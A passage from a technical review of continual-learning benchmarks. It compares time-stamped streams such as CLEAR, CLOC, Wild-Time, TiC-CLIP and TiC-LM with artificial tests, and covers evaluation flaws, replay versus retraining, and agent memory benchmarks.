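The table shows percentage accuracy under the usual protocol for a network trained from scratch and for a linear classifier on a frozen encoder that was pre-trained on the unlabelled first bucket.

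| | Scratch, same bucket | Scratch, next bucket | Scratch, earlier buckets | Encoder, same bucket | Encoder, next bucket | Encoder, earlier buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the newest images | 75.5 | 72.7 | 75.8 | 91.6 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| EWC | 76.6 | 74.3 | 76.5 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| LwF | 77.8 | 75.7 | 79.6 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Experience replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 92.3 |
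| GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 68.9 | 85.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 |

Testing one bucket ahead lowers accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points. A linear classifier trained only on the first labelled bucket scored 90% on that bucket and 82% on the last, a drop of slightly less than a point per bucket.

These results show little forgetting. The method in the first row trains on a store of the newest images that holds exactly one bucket, so it is effectively sequential fine-tuning, yet it scores as well on earlier buckets as on the current one. Replay improves accuracy on earlier buckets by 3.5 points when the network trains from scratch, but by only 0.6 points with the pre-trained encoder. As in CORe50, every bucket contains every class, which would explain why a network with no protection against forgetting does so well.

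The paper also recommends storing recent images instead of a uniform random sample of the past. With the encoder, this raised next-bucket accuracy under the streaming protocol from 89.5% to 91.1%. But the gain may come from training on more images. Storing only the newest images means the model eventually trains on all 33,000, while a uniform sample the size of one bucket admits fewer new images each time, so the model trains on only about 9,700. Storing recent images also improved accuracy on earlier buckets, which the larger number of images explains better than recency does.

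### CLOC: guessing where a photo was taken

Cai, Sener and Koltun (2021) built a much larger stream, CLOC, for *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts*. It contains 39 million photos in chronological order, and the model must guess which of 712 regions of the world each photo comes from. The labels come from the photos' location data, so nobody had to annotate the photos. CLOC's classes aren't balanced, so it can contain label shift and appearance shift at the same time.

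The photos arrive in small batches, and the test-then-train score, called online accuracy, is the average accuracy over all the model's predictions. The task is hard even without a changing stream. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) reports that ordinary training on shuffled CLOC photos reaches only 10 to 20% accuracy on held-out photos. It also cites results from Cai and colleagues as evidence that the data changes strongly over time.

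### Copying the latest labels

Online accuracy has a serious flaw on this stream, because a classifier can beat a random baseline without looking at the photos. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested such a "blind" classifier, which predicts the most common label among the last few examples. It scored 17% on CLOC using the last ten labels, compared with 2% for a random baseline. It scored 50% on CGLM, a stream of 460,000 landmark photos from Wikimedia Commons with 10,788 classes, by copying only the previous label.

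People often upload several photos from the same trip in a row, which probably explains why neighbouring labels agree so often. A network can use this pattern to predict labels without learning to recognise places. To demonstrate this, Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, which trains only the output layer of a pre-trained network and only on the newest examples. The table compares it with a network whose layers are all trained on a random sample of everything seen so far. Scores are in percent, and "past photos" means held-out photos from the whole stream, used for testing at the end.

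| | CGLM, online | CGLM, past photos | CLOC, online | CLOC, past photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Random sample of the past | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

OverAdapt wins clearly on online accuracy, although it retains almost nothing.

Hammoud and colleagues propose testing further ahead. After training on example $t$, the model predicts an example $S$ places beyond the next one:

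$$a_t = \mathbb{1}\left[f_t(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}\right]$$

Averaging $a_t$ over the stream gives near-future accuracy, and setting $S = 0$ gives ordinary online accuracy. They choose the smallest $S$ at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, so that the data has little time to change in other ways. $S$ was 256 examples for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. If CLOC's photos were spread evenly over ten years, 16,384 of them would cover about a day and a half.

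With this shift, methods that train on the newest examples lost about 70 points on CGLM, while those that sample the whole past scored about the same. The ranking reversed on both streams. Methods that stayed accurate on old photos were also accurate on photos from the near future, as one would expect if the same places keep returning.

The new measure also removes some legitimate information. A festival may draw many photographers to one city for a day, and a system that receives correct locations immediately would be right to use them. But its score would depend on how fast the labels arrive as well as on what it recognises in the photos. Reporting the blind classifier's score next to the others would show how much of their online accuracy could come from copying.

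### Four streams beyond Flickr photos

Other time-stamped benchmarks draw on a wider range of sources. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) contains five smaller datasets, including school portraits and hospital records. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) uses captioned web images to train models like CLIP. For language models, which learn to predict text, *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses successive copies of Wikipedia, and *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) uses more than a decade of web pages.

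| | Source | Size | Period | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time | Portraits, satellite images, hospital records, headlines, preprint titles | About 33,000 to 2 million examples per dataset | 1930–2013 for the oldest, 2007–2022 for the newest | Train before a cut-off date and test after it, or test on the next few periods |
| TiC-CLIP | Web crawls, with smaller sets from Flickr and Reddit | 12.7 billion image-caption pairs | 2014–2022 | Match images and captions from every year |
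| TemporalWiki | English Wikipedia and Wikidata | 4.6 billion tokens per copy, about 350 million changed per month | August to December 2021 | Predict changed and unchanged facts |
| TiC-LM | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 2.9 trillion tokens | May 2013 to July 2024 | Predict unseen pages from every month, plus questions and documentation by date |

TiC-LM has 114 time steps, while the earlier time-stamped text benchmarks that Li and colleagues list have at most 12.

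### How quickly accuracy falls

Wild-Time gives the broadest set of measurements. The table compares how models trained in the ordinary way on past data score on unseen examples from the training period and on examples from later years. All scores are percentages. They measure accuracy, except for hospital deaths, where they give the probability that the model ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived.

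| | Training period | Later period | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in school portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| News category from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Research field from a preprint title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The mean drop is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score, although the paper's abstract gives an average of 20%. The drops can't be compared as rates of decline because the test periods differ so much in length. The portrait test covers about four decades after 1970, while the satellite test covers only the two years after training ends.

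Even within one source, some subjects change much faster than others. Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's original CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with newer models of the same kind. The older models were about 8% less accurate at matching images and captions from 2021 and 2022, and the gap was especially wide for captions that mentioned COVID-19. On ImageNet's object classes, the gap was only about 1%, but it was about 4% for motor vehicles. There was little difference on Flickr data. The models differ in more than the age of their training data, but the older ones did relatively worse only on recent captions, which suggests that the age of the data is the main cause.

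Web text also changes at different speeds. Li and colleagues measure a language model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less accurately. Because some months are harder to predict than others, they compare each result with that of a model trained on all months up to July 2024. A model updated every month without any protection against forgetting had about 16% higher perplexity than this reference on pages from after its training ended. The figure was 10% for news sites and 6% for Wikipedia. These are averages over all later months, which on average fall a little under four years after the end of training.

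### Gradual trends, sudden events and returning classes

In CLEAR, accuracy falls steadily as the test bucket gets further from the training bucket, so the change looks smooth. Wild-Time's results also look fairly gradual, but Yao and colleagues selected datasets with gradual drops and left out some with sudden ones, so their benchmark can't show how common gradual change is.

Accuracy can recover over time without new training, because data doesn't always change in one direction. Models trained on school portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, perhaps because hairstyles in the 1990s were closer to those from before 1970.

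Some changes are abrupt, such as the arrival of new subjects with COVID-19. Li and colleagues report that the shares of Common Crawl pages from Wikipedia and from major news sites both dropped sharply in 2017. Coarse time steps can hide such events. Garg and colleagues have monthly timestamps but group the data by year in their experiments, and CLEAR shuffles all the data within each bucket.

It is harder to tell how often old classes disappear and return, because the way these datasets were built largely determines which classes appear when. CLEAR has every class in every time bucket. For the test on news headlines, Yao and colleagues kept only the 11 categories that appear in every year, which excludes any that disappeared. TiC-LM provides some evidence of old material returning. A model's performance on Wikipedia facts from a given month often peaked years after it had trained on that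 month's web pages, even without replay, probably because later pages contained the same facts.

### Replay, retraining and specialised methods

On these streams, elaborate methods rarely beat simple ones, especially when the comparison accounts for computation. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) tested seven methods on CLOC and assumed that photos keep arriving while the model trains. A method that needs twice as much computation as simple replay can then train on only every second batch, and it uses an outdated model in the meantime. The table gives online accuracy in percent with 40,000 stored photos.

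| | Computation relative to replay | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 1 | 20.3 |
| ACE | 1 | 19.4 |
| LwF | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | 2 | 16.1 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 13.6 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| GSS | 6 | 9.1 |

Simple replay is the most accurate method, and accuracy generally falls as methods require more computation. PoLRS, which adjusts the learning rate by training three copies of the network, is much less accurate than replay even though its designers built it for CLOC. Slowing the stream down did not help the methods that require more computation. When Ghunaim and colleagues gave replay the same amount of computation as each of the other methods, it beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17.

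However, these scores are online accuracy, and the blind classifier gets 17% on the same stream. Four of the seven methods score lower. The comparison slightly disadvantages the methods, because they must predict 128 photos at a time, while the blind classifier can apparently use the previous photo's label. Still, replay's lead over the blind classifier is small, and Ghunaim and colleagues' version replays recently seen photos, which may help it exploit repeated labels.

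Simple methods still do well on near-future accuracy. When Hammoud and colleagues allowed one update per batch, plain replay was one of the two best methods on CLOC, at about 13%. A nearest-neighbour classifier on a frozen encoder, which trains no network, was best on CGLM, at 29%. With five to ten updates per batch, the best method on both streams was replay with a modified output layer that compares the directions of features and weights. It reached 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC.

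TiC-CLIP and TiC-LM compare replay with the usual industry practice of retraining from scratch. In the large version of TiC-CLIP, a model that continued training on only each new year's data averaged 52.6% on earlier years, compared with 62.1% when it also replayed all the old data. Retraining from scratch every year reached 64.3% but needed four times as much computation. On the current year and later years, the three approaches scored within about a point of each other. They differed more on ImageNet, a test that doesn't change with time, scoring 44.7% without replay, 48.9% with it and 53.6% with retraining.

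The results for TiC-LM follow a similar pattern. The table shows log-perplexity relative to the model trained on all months, so lower is better. A value of 0.082 means about 8.5% higher perplexity. The models have three billion parameters, and each updated one trains on 440 billion tokens in total.

| | Earlier months | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, no protection | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
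| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, half old data | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Replay, half old data, learning rate lowered over time | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

LwF does not help here, and EWC prevents only about a third of the loss on earlier months. The best form of replay matches retraining on earlier months and beats it on current ones, since a retrained model can be up to two years out of date. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the single updated model. But by the end, the updated model had been trained on twice as many tokens as the last retrained one. When Li and colleagues trained both on the same number of tokens, retraining was better in all three columns. Replay's advantage therefore comes from reusing earlier training, not from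 learning more per token.

In both benchmarks, replay mainly improves performance on old data and does little for the next period. This seems to contradict Hammoud and colleagues, who found that retaining what was learned earlier also helps with the near future. The results may differ because of how much new data the unprotected model trains on at a time. A year of shuffled images contains a wide variety of subjects, while a small batch of consecutive photos may come from only a few trips.

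Whether replay helps also depends on the subject. In TiC-LM, replay improved predictions of mathematics answers and of documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995, but worsened predictions for programming questions and for PyTorch, a library from 2016.

TemporalWiki tests updating a model by training only on the sentences that changed since the previous copy of Wikipedia. Combined with continual-learning methods, this gave perplexity similar to or better than training on the whole new copy, with 12 times less computation. The experiment covers only four monthly updates, so it can't show whether small losses would build up over years.

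Wild-Time gives the least favourable results for continual-learning methods. None of the 13 methods tested was consistently better than ordinary training on all past data in random order. Compared with that baseline, fine-tuning in time order without protection against forgetting raised accuracy on preprint titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, probably because it gives recent examples more influence, but lowered accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. EWC scored within two points of this unprotected fine-tuning on every task except hospital readmission, where it scored about four points higher.

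### One history with many causes

On CORe50, the final score of sequential fine-tuning depended heavily on the order of the sessions. This variation can't be measured on a time-stamped stream, because the years have only one order. CLEAR's standard deviations are mostly below half a point, but they come from repeating the training on the same decade, so they don't show whether a method would rank equally well on a different one. Testing on several unrelated streams, as Wild-Time does, is the closest substitute.

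The causes of a drop in accuracy are also hard to separate. Between 2004 and 2014, computers changed, as did cameras and the people who used Flickr. Garg and colleagues noticed that newer web images were of better quality and less often showed an object on a white background. A model may therefore fail on a recent image of a bus because of the bus, the camera or the composition, and accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

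Some of the measured change comes from how people collect and process the data. TiC-CLIP dates an image by when a web crawler first found it, which can be long after someone took it. TiC-CLIP also reports signs that a popular filter, which keeps web images that an existing CLIP model scores highly, favours older images. Models trained on the filtered data did 6% better on fixed tests but more than 5% worse on the time-stamped ones. CLEAR uses CLIP to find its labelled images, which could introduce a similar bias.

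Databases also change for reasons other than events in the world. Jang and colleagues compared copies of Wikidata from August and September 2021 and counted 1.2 million new or changed facts. Only 1,776 remained after they matched the facts to changed Wikipedia articles and removed unsuitable ones. Old streams can also lose data. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* reports that about 5% of the CLOC photos could no longer be downloaded or opened, so recent scores don't come from quite the same stream as the original ones.

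Pre-trained models create a further problem because they may have been trained on data from after the point in the stream where the test begins. CLEAR's own encoder avoids this by training only on the first bucket, but OverAdapt uses an encoder trained on a billion Instagram photos, many of which may be newer than the CLOC photos it classifies. CLEAR and CLOC are still in use, for example in *DuoCL* (2026), which also includes comparisons that start from pre-trained networks. If a network was trained on recent web images, a stream that ends in 2014 cannot test how well it handles future data.

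TiC-LM handles this more strictly. Its models are trained from scratch, starting with the first month. Li and colleagues left out a standard quality filter because it had been trained on data from all the months, and they removed duplicate pages only within each month. Anyone testing an existing language model on the benchmark still has to check when that model's training data ends, since training data that includes web pages from 2025 probably contains much of the text that TiC-LM treats as new.

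## How far each test is from real-world change, and whether that matters

Time-stamped streams provide a standard for judging artificial tests. The table compares a typical version of each artificial test with the changes recorded in CLEAR, CLOC, Wild-Time and the web-text benchmarks.

| | Split CIFAR-100 | CORe50, new instances | Gaussian CIFAR-100 | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies change | Yes, abruptly | No | Yes, smoothly | Yes, unless the designers balance them |
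| Appearance changes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct labels change | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Old classes return | Never | In every session | Not once their peak has passed | Sometimes |
| Boundaries exist | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the experimenter adds them |
| Speed of change varies | Jumps at fixed intervals | Jumps at fixed intervals | Steady | Yes |
| Neighbouring examples are correlated | Only by class | Yes, in video order | Only by class | Yes |
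| Labels arrive late | No | No | No | Depends on the source |
| Future data is scored | No | No, only unseen sessions | No | In some tests |

Recorded streams often combine a label shift with an appearance shift, while each artificial test produces only one. A method could do well on all three tests and still fail when a class becomes rarer and changes appearance at the same time.

Scores probably depend most on whether old classes return. If some classes in a real stream stay and others disappear for a while, a model will probably forget more than it does on CORe50 and less than it does on Split CIFAR-100.

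Only the Gaussian stream has no boundaries, but it changes unusually steadily. Recorded streams mix slow trends with sudden events, such as the arrival of COVID-19 as a subject. Split CIFAR-100 would therefore be easier than most real streams, and the Gaussian stream harder, for a method that adapts only after its error jumps.

Of the three benchmarks, only CORe50 has neighbouring examples that share more than their class, as neighbouring examples in CLOC often do. Many experimenters remove this similarity by shuffling CORe50's frames.

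### What benchmark descriptions leave out

Comparisons like this require knowing what each stream contains. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmarks and recorded whether each one specifies how varied the data is within each task, how similar the tasks are and how quickly the data changes.

Descriptions of Split CIFAR-100 specify that the change is abrupt and that tasks share no classes, but not how similar the classes within a random task are. A high score could therefore come from telling similar animals apart or from telling animals from vehicles. The number of classes per task also varies across papers, from 2 to 50.

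Only LIBERO, a robot-manipulation benchmark, specifies which factors vary within a group of tasks, and it doesn't specify how much they vary. Continual World, another robot benchmark, is the only one that measures how tasks are related. It reports how much training on each task helps a reference agent with every other task.

More realistic benchmarks are not necessarily better described. Korte and colleagues had to infer that CORe50's sessions change abruptly, and for CLOC they found no statement of how fast the data changes. Their review doesn't include a Gaussian stream, but the width and spacing of the stream's curves would specify the speed of change exactly, if the paper gives the correct formula.

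The review also found that benchmarks rarely separate the speed of change from the way the model gets the data. Most benchmarks with abrupt changes present the data in blocks that the model can go through repeatedly, and none varies one property while holding the other fixed on the same stream. The L2P comparison had the same problem because the model made five passes over the split stream and one over the Gaussian stream.

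### The case against artificial streams

Some researchers who use these tests also criticize them. Wang and colleagues, whose method L2P scored 88% on the Gaussian stream, call that stream "synthetic and still far from realistic" and ask for more complex benchmarks.

Nasri, Gutiérrez-Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Continual Learning Approach using Pre-trained Models*, label the class-incremental test "Unrealistic CL". They argue that researchers have designed methods for a stream in which classes arrive in separate groups and never return. In their alternative, RealCL, any class may appear in any task, so cats and dogs from the first task may return in the tenth. The class-incremental test's disjoint groups are a special case of this setting.

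However, RealCL forms its tasks at random, whereas real change often follows a pattern. Winter coats return every year, and a new model of phone replaces an old one. If the tasks are random draws from one fixed collection, the stream has no lasting trend. RealCL can test whether a method depends on classes never returning, but it gives little evidence about how the method would handle seasonal change. CORe50's mixed protocol had already let objects return in 2017.

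In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar, Jeon and colleagues object to unnatural changes too, such as giving every picture a new random label. They also worry that the source datasets are too small. If a large enough network can master everything in the stream, it never has to select what to keep. They argue that in the real world, a learner with more capacity should always be able to do substantially better.

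They turn this into a criterion for benchmarks. Let $\mathcal{L}(c)$ be the lowest error that any learner can reach if it can hold only $c$ units of information about the past. They call an environment "$k$-complex" when, for large $c$, this error stays between two fixed multiples of $c^{-k}$:

$$a\,c^{-k} \le \mathcal{L}(c) \le b\,c^{-k}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and don't depend on $c$. With $k = 1$, ten times the capacity cuts the error to about a tenth, however large the learner is. Kumar and colleagues say that extra capacity soon stops helping on existing benchmarks. They also require that the best learner of any fixed size never stops learning.

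The environment Kumar and colleagues propose is itself artificial. It uses Rule 110, a simple program that repeatedly updates a row of 0s and 1s, setting each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The learner sees only part of the row and must predict what comes next. The rule never changes, but cells outside the learner's view keep affecting those inside it. In a small experiment, deeper networks had lower error, roughly as the formula requires. Kumar and colleagues therefore want better artificial tests, and value the quick, small-scale experiments these allow.

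### What artificial tests do better

Korte and colleagues say that benchmarks made by splitting or transforming a dataset require few resources, are reproducible and allow comparison across papers. They credit these benchmarks with much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting, because the construction holds many factors fixed. For example, Michel and colleagues ran the replay method OCM on the same pictures with both sharp and blurred task boundaries, which showed that OCM is sensitive to badly timed boundary signals. CLOC could not have shown this, because it has no second version with the same photos and different boundaries.

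An experimenter can also rerun an artificial test in a different order, as with the CORe50 sessions, to check that a good score doesn't come from a lucky sequence.

The cause of a drop in accuracy is also easier to identify in an artificial test than on a recorded stream. The experimenter knows when lions left the artificial stream and that lions still look the same, so a later drop in accuracy on lions must come from the learner.

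Realistic data doesn't guarantee a meaningful score either, since a program that only copies recent labels can beat several continual-learning methods on CLOC.

The strength of the criticism therefore depends on what claim a test is used to support. Artificial tests give better evidence about causes, such as whether a method fails because it needs to know when tasks change. They give weak evidence about which method to deploy, because rankings already differ from one artificial test to another. Korte and colleagues report that the team behind the driving benchmark CLAD surveyed earlier tests and concluded that most represent extreme problems, not typical ones. An extreme case can make a weakness easy to see without showing how much it matters in ordinary use.

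### Does a model need to keep everything?

All three tests give old material the same weight as new material. In the class-incremental and Gaussian versions of CIFAR-100, a class that disappeared early in the stream counts as much in the final score as one that has just arrived. CORe50 tests all 50 objects equally. Scoring this way assumes that the model will have equal need for everything it has learned.

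*Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much this assumption can matter. Researchers took a language model trained on news up to 2017 and updated it with articles from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity fell by 10% on the new years and rose by 5% on earlier ones. The update made the model worse if every year counts equally, but better for someone who uses it to process current news.

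Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, argue that joint training is the right goal only if the future resembles the past as a whole. They compared two extreme learners. A joint learner trains on all the data so far, as if it had an unlimited replay store. An independent learner resets its parameters at every new task and trains only on the current data. Both make the same number of updates with the same batch size. They scored each learner by its average performance on the current task throughout training, ignoring performance on old tasks.

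The table shows accuracy for the two image streams and success rate for the robot tasks, in percent.

| | Independent learner | Joint learner |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, ten years of photos | 46.5 | 68.1 |
| Five unrelated image datasets | 47.0 | 43.0 |
| Ten robot-arm tasks, from easy to hard | 51.4 | 27.4 |

Old data helped on CLEAR, where the classes change slowly, and hurt on the other two. To explain this, Lanzillotta and colleagues divide the joint learner's lead on a task into two parts:

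$$\text{lead} = (\delta_{\text{ind}} - \delta_{\text{joint}}) - I$$

Here $\delta$ is a learner's average extra error while it is still learning the task. $I$ is the joint learner's extra error once both have finished learning, which is positive if the old data conflicts with the new. As tasks get longer, the extra error of the learning period spreads over more steps, while $I$ stays the same. If $I$ is positive, the joint learner falls behind when tasks last longer than

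$$N^* = \frac{\Delta_{\text{ind}} - \Delta_{\text{joint}}}{I}$$

steps, where $\Delta$ is the extra error added up over all the steps of a task. For example, suppose that starting from scratch adds 0.15 to the error rate for 1,000 steps, a total of 150, and that the joint learner has no such cost. If old data permanently adds 0.05 to the error rate, keeping it pays off only for tasks shorter than 150 / 0.05 = 3,000 steps.

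On CLEAR, Lanzillotta and colleagues increased training from 3,000 to 12,000 steps per time bucket, and the joint learner's lead over the restarted network fell from 22 to 9 points. Four times as many steps would have cut the lead to about 5 points if it had shrunk in proportion, but it fell less because the restarted network had not finished learning in the shorter runs. With 12,000 steps, the two learners had almost the same accuracy by the end of each bucket, so the old photos made little difference by then.

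Much of the lead over the independent learner on CLEAR may come from the resets and not from the missing photos. That learner discards both its earlier photos and its parameters, so comparing other methods with it can't separate the two effects. In the original CLEAR experiments, a network that kept its parameters but stored only the newest photos came within two points of replay on the current bucket.

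Lanzillotta and colleagues also controlled the amount of conflict by modifying CIFAR-10. In one version, each task scrambled the pixels in a central patch. In another, each task randomly relabelled a fraction of the pictures. In both versions, larger changes reduced the joint learner's advantage. Relabelling caused more conflict because the same picture had different correct answers in different tasks. None of the three standard tests includes such changes, although they are the clearest reason to discard old knowledge.

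A learner can also keep only the last few tasks. Lanzillotta and colleagues simulated a world in which the best parameters drift at random. They calculated that the learner should keep 173 tasks if each lasted one step, 17 if each lasted ten, two if each lasted 100, and only the current one if each lasted 1,000. In theory, the learner should keep every task if the best parameters stay within a fixed region, and only the current one if they move steadily in one direction. The calculation uses the true rate of drift, which a real learner would have to estimate.

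Kumar and colleagues instead change the definition of forgetting so that it depends on the future:

$$\text{forgetting at step } t+1 = \mathbb{I}\left(X_{t+2:T};\, U_t \mid U_{t+1}, X_{t+1}\right)$$

$U_t$ is what the learner holds in memory at step $t$, and $X$ stands for the observations. The formula measures the amount of information about future observations that the learner had before its latest update and can no longer get from its memory or the newest observation. Losing the ability to recognise lions adds nothing to this amount if no lion ever appears again.

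But we can rarely predict what a learner will encounter again. A household robot may go back to a room after months, and recognizing a rare disease matters when it reappears, even if it hardly affects average accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues limit their claim to performance on current data and accept joint training as the standard where memory matters for other reasons. The equal weights in Split CIFAR-100 are reasonable for a system that may need any class again, but less suitable for one that follows the news or has to replace outdated facts.

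### Storage limits and the cost of computation

Continual-learning tests are also built on assumptions about which resource is scarce. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited the number of stored examples, and most stored no raw examples. More than half never mentioned how much computation their methods needed.

The storage limits in image tests make little sense as a way to save money, since 2,000 CIFAR-100 pictures take up only about 6 megabytes uncompressed. Such a limit could represent the difficulty of storing a much larger dataset, or a rule against a company keeping certain data, but an experimenter should say which.

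Verwimp and colleagues show that which resource is scarce depends on the application. A company that corrects facts in a large model often still has the training data, and mainly wants to avoid the computation of retraining. The same is usually true when it adapts a model to a specialised field on its own servers. Because a robot vacuum cleaner's pictures show the inside of someone's home, it may have to learn on the device, where both memory and computation are limited. On very small devices, reading and writing memory can use up to 99% of the energy, so using a large store of data can take a lot of energy even if the data fits in memory.

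The choice of limit can change which method looks best. A ban on stored pictures favours L2P, which needs none. When Ghunaim and colleagues limited computation on CLOC instead, simple replay did better than more elaborate methods. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023), one of the three exceptions in the review by Verwimp and colleagues, compares common methods under a limit on computation but lets them store all the data.

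Korte and colleagues note that computation replaces storage as the limit when developers continue to pre-train a language model on new text, because training again on an old document leaves less time for new ones. Lanzillotta and colleagues use this kind of limit in their comparison. Both learners get the same number of updates, and the joint learner isn't penalized for storing more data.

### Chained datasets for language models

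Tests of language models often repeat the design of the image tests on a larger scale. TRACE, for example, presents datasets one after another in a fixed order, with abrupt switches. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, report that training this way weakened instruction following and safety behaviour as well as general abilities.

*MLLM-CL* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces two such sequences for models that take both pictures and text. The domain sequence goes from satellite images to medicine, driving, science and finance, and each test set comes from the same source as the training data. The ability sequence goes from reading text in images to mathematics, visual perception and using screens. Its test questions come from different datasets than its training data, to check whether the model has learned a general skill.

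The table shows accuracy in percent after the last task of each sequence. Zhao and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model LLaVA-v1.5 by adding small sets of new parameters. Sequential fine-tuning uses the same set for every task. Their method, MR-LoRA, trains a separate set for each task and a router that chooses between them.

| | Original model | Sequential fine-tuning | MR-LoRA |
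|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 32.3 | 26.8 | 79.9 |
| Medicine | 28.3 | 25.8 | 62.7 |
| Driving | 15.6 | 0.8 | 51.9 |
| Science | 35.6 | 18.7 | 52.5 |
| Finance | 62.6 | 70.4 | 89.7 |
| Reading text in images | 31.1 | 10.8 | 35.0 |
| Mathematics and logic | 25.6 | 26.4 | 33.1 |
| Visual perception | 60.9 | 27.2 | 62.1 |
| Using screens | 25.0 | 30.8 | 29.3 |

Despite its name, the domain sequence has more in common with 5-datasets than with CORe50, because each task has different questions and answers. The tasks are also easy to tell apart. With only 20 examples per domain, the router chose the matching set of parameters for 92% to 100% of the questions. The model can therefore avoid most forgetting by recognising which domain a question comes from and using parameters that later training did not change. This is close to training a separate network for each task, so the high scores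 are a poor measure of how well the model combines knowledge from several domains. On science questions, MR-LoRA did beat a model trained on science alone, but only by about two points.

MR-LoRA's average gain over the original model is 32 points in the domain sequence and 4 in the ability sequence. The two sequences also differ in training data, but the contrast suggests that some of the larger gain comes from learning the style of a particular dataset. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for taking test data from the same source as the training data, but their domain sequence does the same.

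Some of the measured forgetting may also be superficial. Zhao and colleagues found that several methods gave answers in the style of the latest task, including answer options that the question didn't offer. Hou and colleagues describe related work on "spurious forgetting", in which a language model stops responding as a task requires but keeps the underlying knowledge. Image networks behave similarly when their output layer favours recent classes even though their features still contain information about earlier ones.

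Data order also matters for language models. Korte and colleagues cite an experiment in which continued pre-training matched full retraining when the new text arrived as a mixture of subjects, but did poorly when the same text arrived one subject at a time. A chained test therefore probably exaggerates the forgetting a developer would see after mixing the new data.

### Agents that learn without changing their parameters

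Classical tests assume that learning happens during training and changes the model's parameters. Hou and colleagues point out that an agent (a language model that acts through tools) can also learn after deployment by keeping notes or building a library of skills.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning in six domains. Each is a sequence of problems with a hidden structure that the agent can discover. In one domain, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names. A correct answer scores higher if the agent uses fewer of its 15 allowed queries, so an agent that remembers what the columns mean should improve.

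The main score compares the same system with and without its history:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. If a system scores 0.6 without its history and 0.8 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%. Knowledge from before the stream raises both scores, so it doesn't count as learning. Tests of pre-trained image networks also have the problem of separating prior knowledge from learning.

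The sequences also include changes that the standard image tests lack. Halfway through the database questions, a migration adds a column with updated prices and leaves the old column in place, so a query that used to be right becomes wrong. In a poker domain, the agent faces three opponents with different habits one after another, and two of them return later. Another domain gives the agent no feedback on its answers.

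The table compares systems that all use GPT-5.4. Reward is relative to GPT-5.4 without any history, and cost is the average per run.

| | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the model's input | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 15.1 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Codex, a coding agent that condenses its history | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | 4.6 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
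| Notepad that the model edits | 8.0 | 7.8 | 14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The best overall result, a 25.4% gain, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history. But Mem0 matched the full history on gain, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad scored slightly higher than the full history (9.4% vs. 6.2%). The sequences contain at most 120 problems, so they don't show what happens when the history becomes too long to keep. The models date from December 2025 to April 2026, and newer ones may use their history better.

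To earn the maximum reward in most of the domains, the agent would need to start with knowledge it can get only by learning. For example, it would have to answer the first database question correctly without running a single query. A gain of 25% is therefore a quarter of a range whose upper end no learner could reach. Image tests that count classes the model hasn't seen yet have a similar fault.

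The designers also scheduled the changes by hand. In the programming domain, the agent fixes nine bugs in one project, then switches abruptly to another project and fixes ten more. Asawa and colleagues use such switches to separate retaining old knowledge from adapting to new conditions, and they measure retention on the first problem after each switch. The programming domain has only one such problem per run, which is very little evidence.

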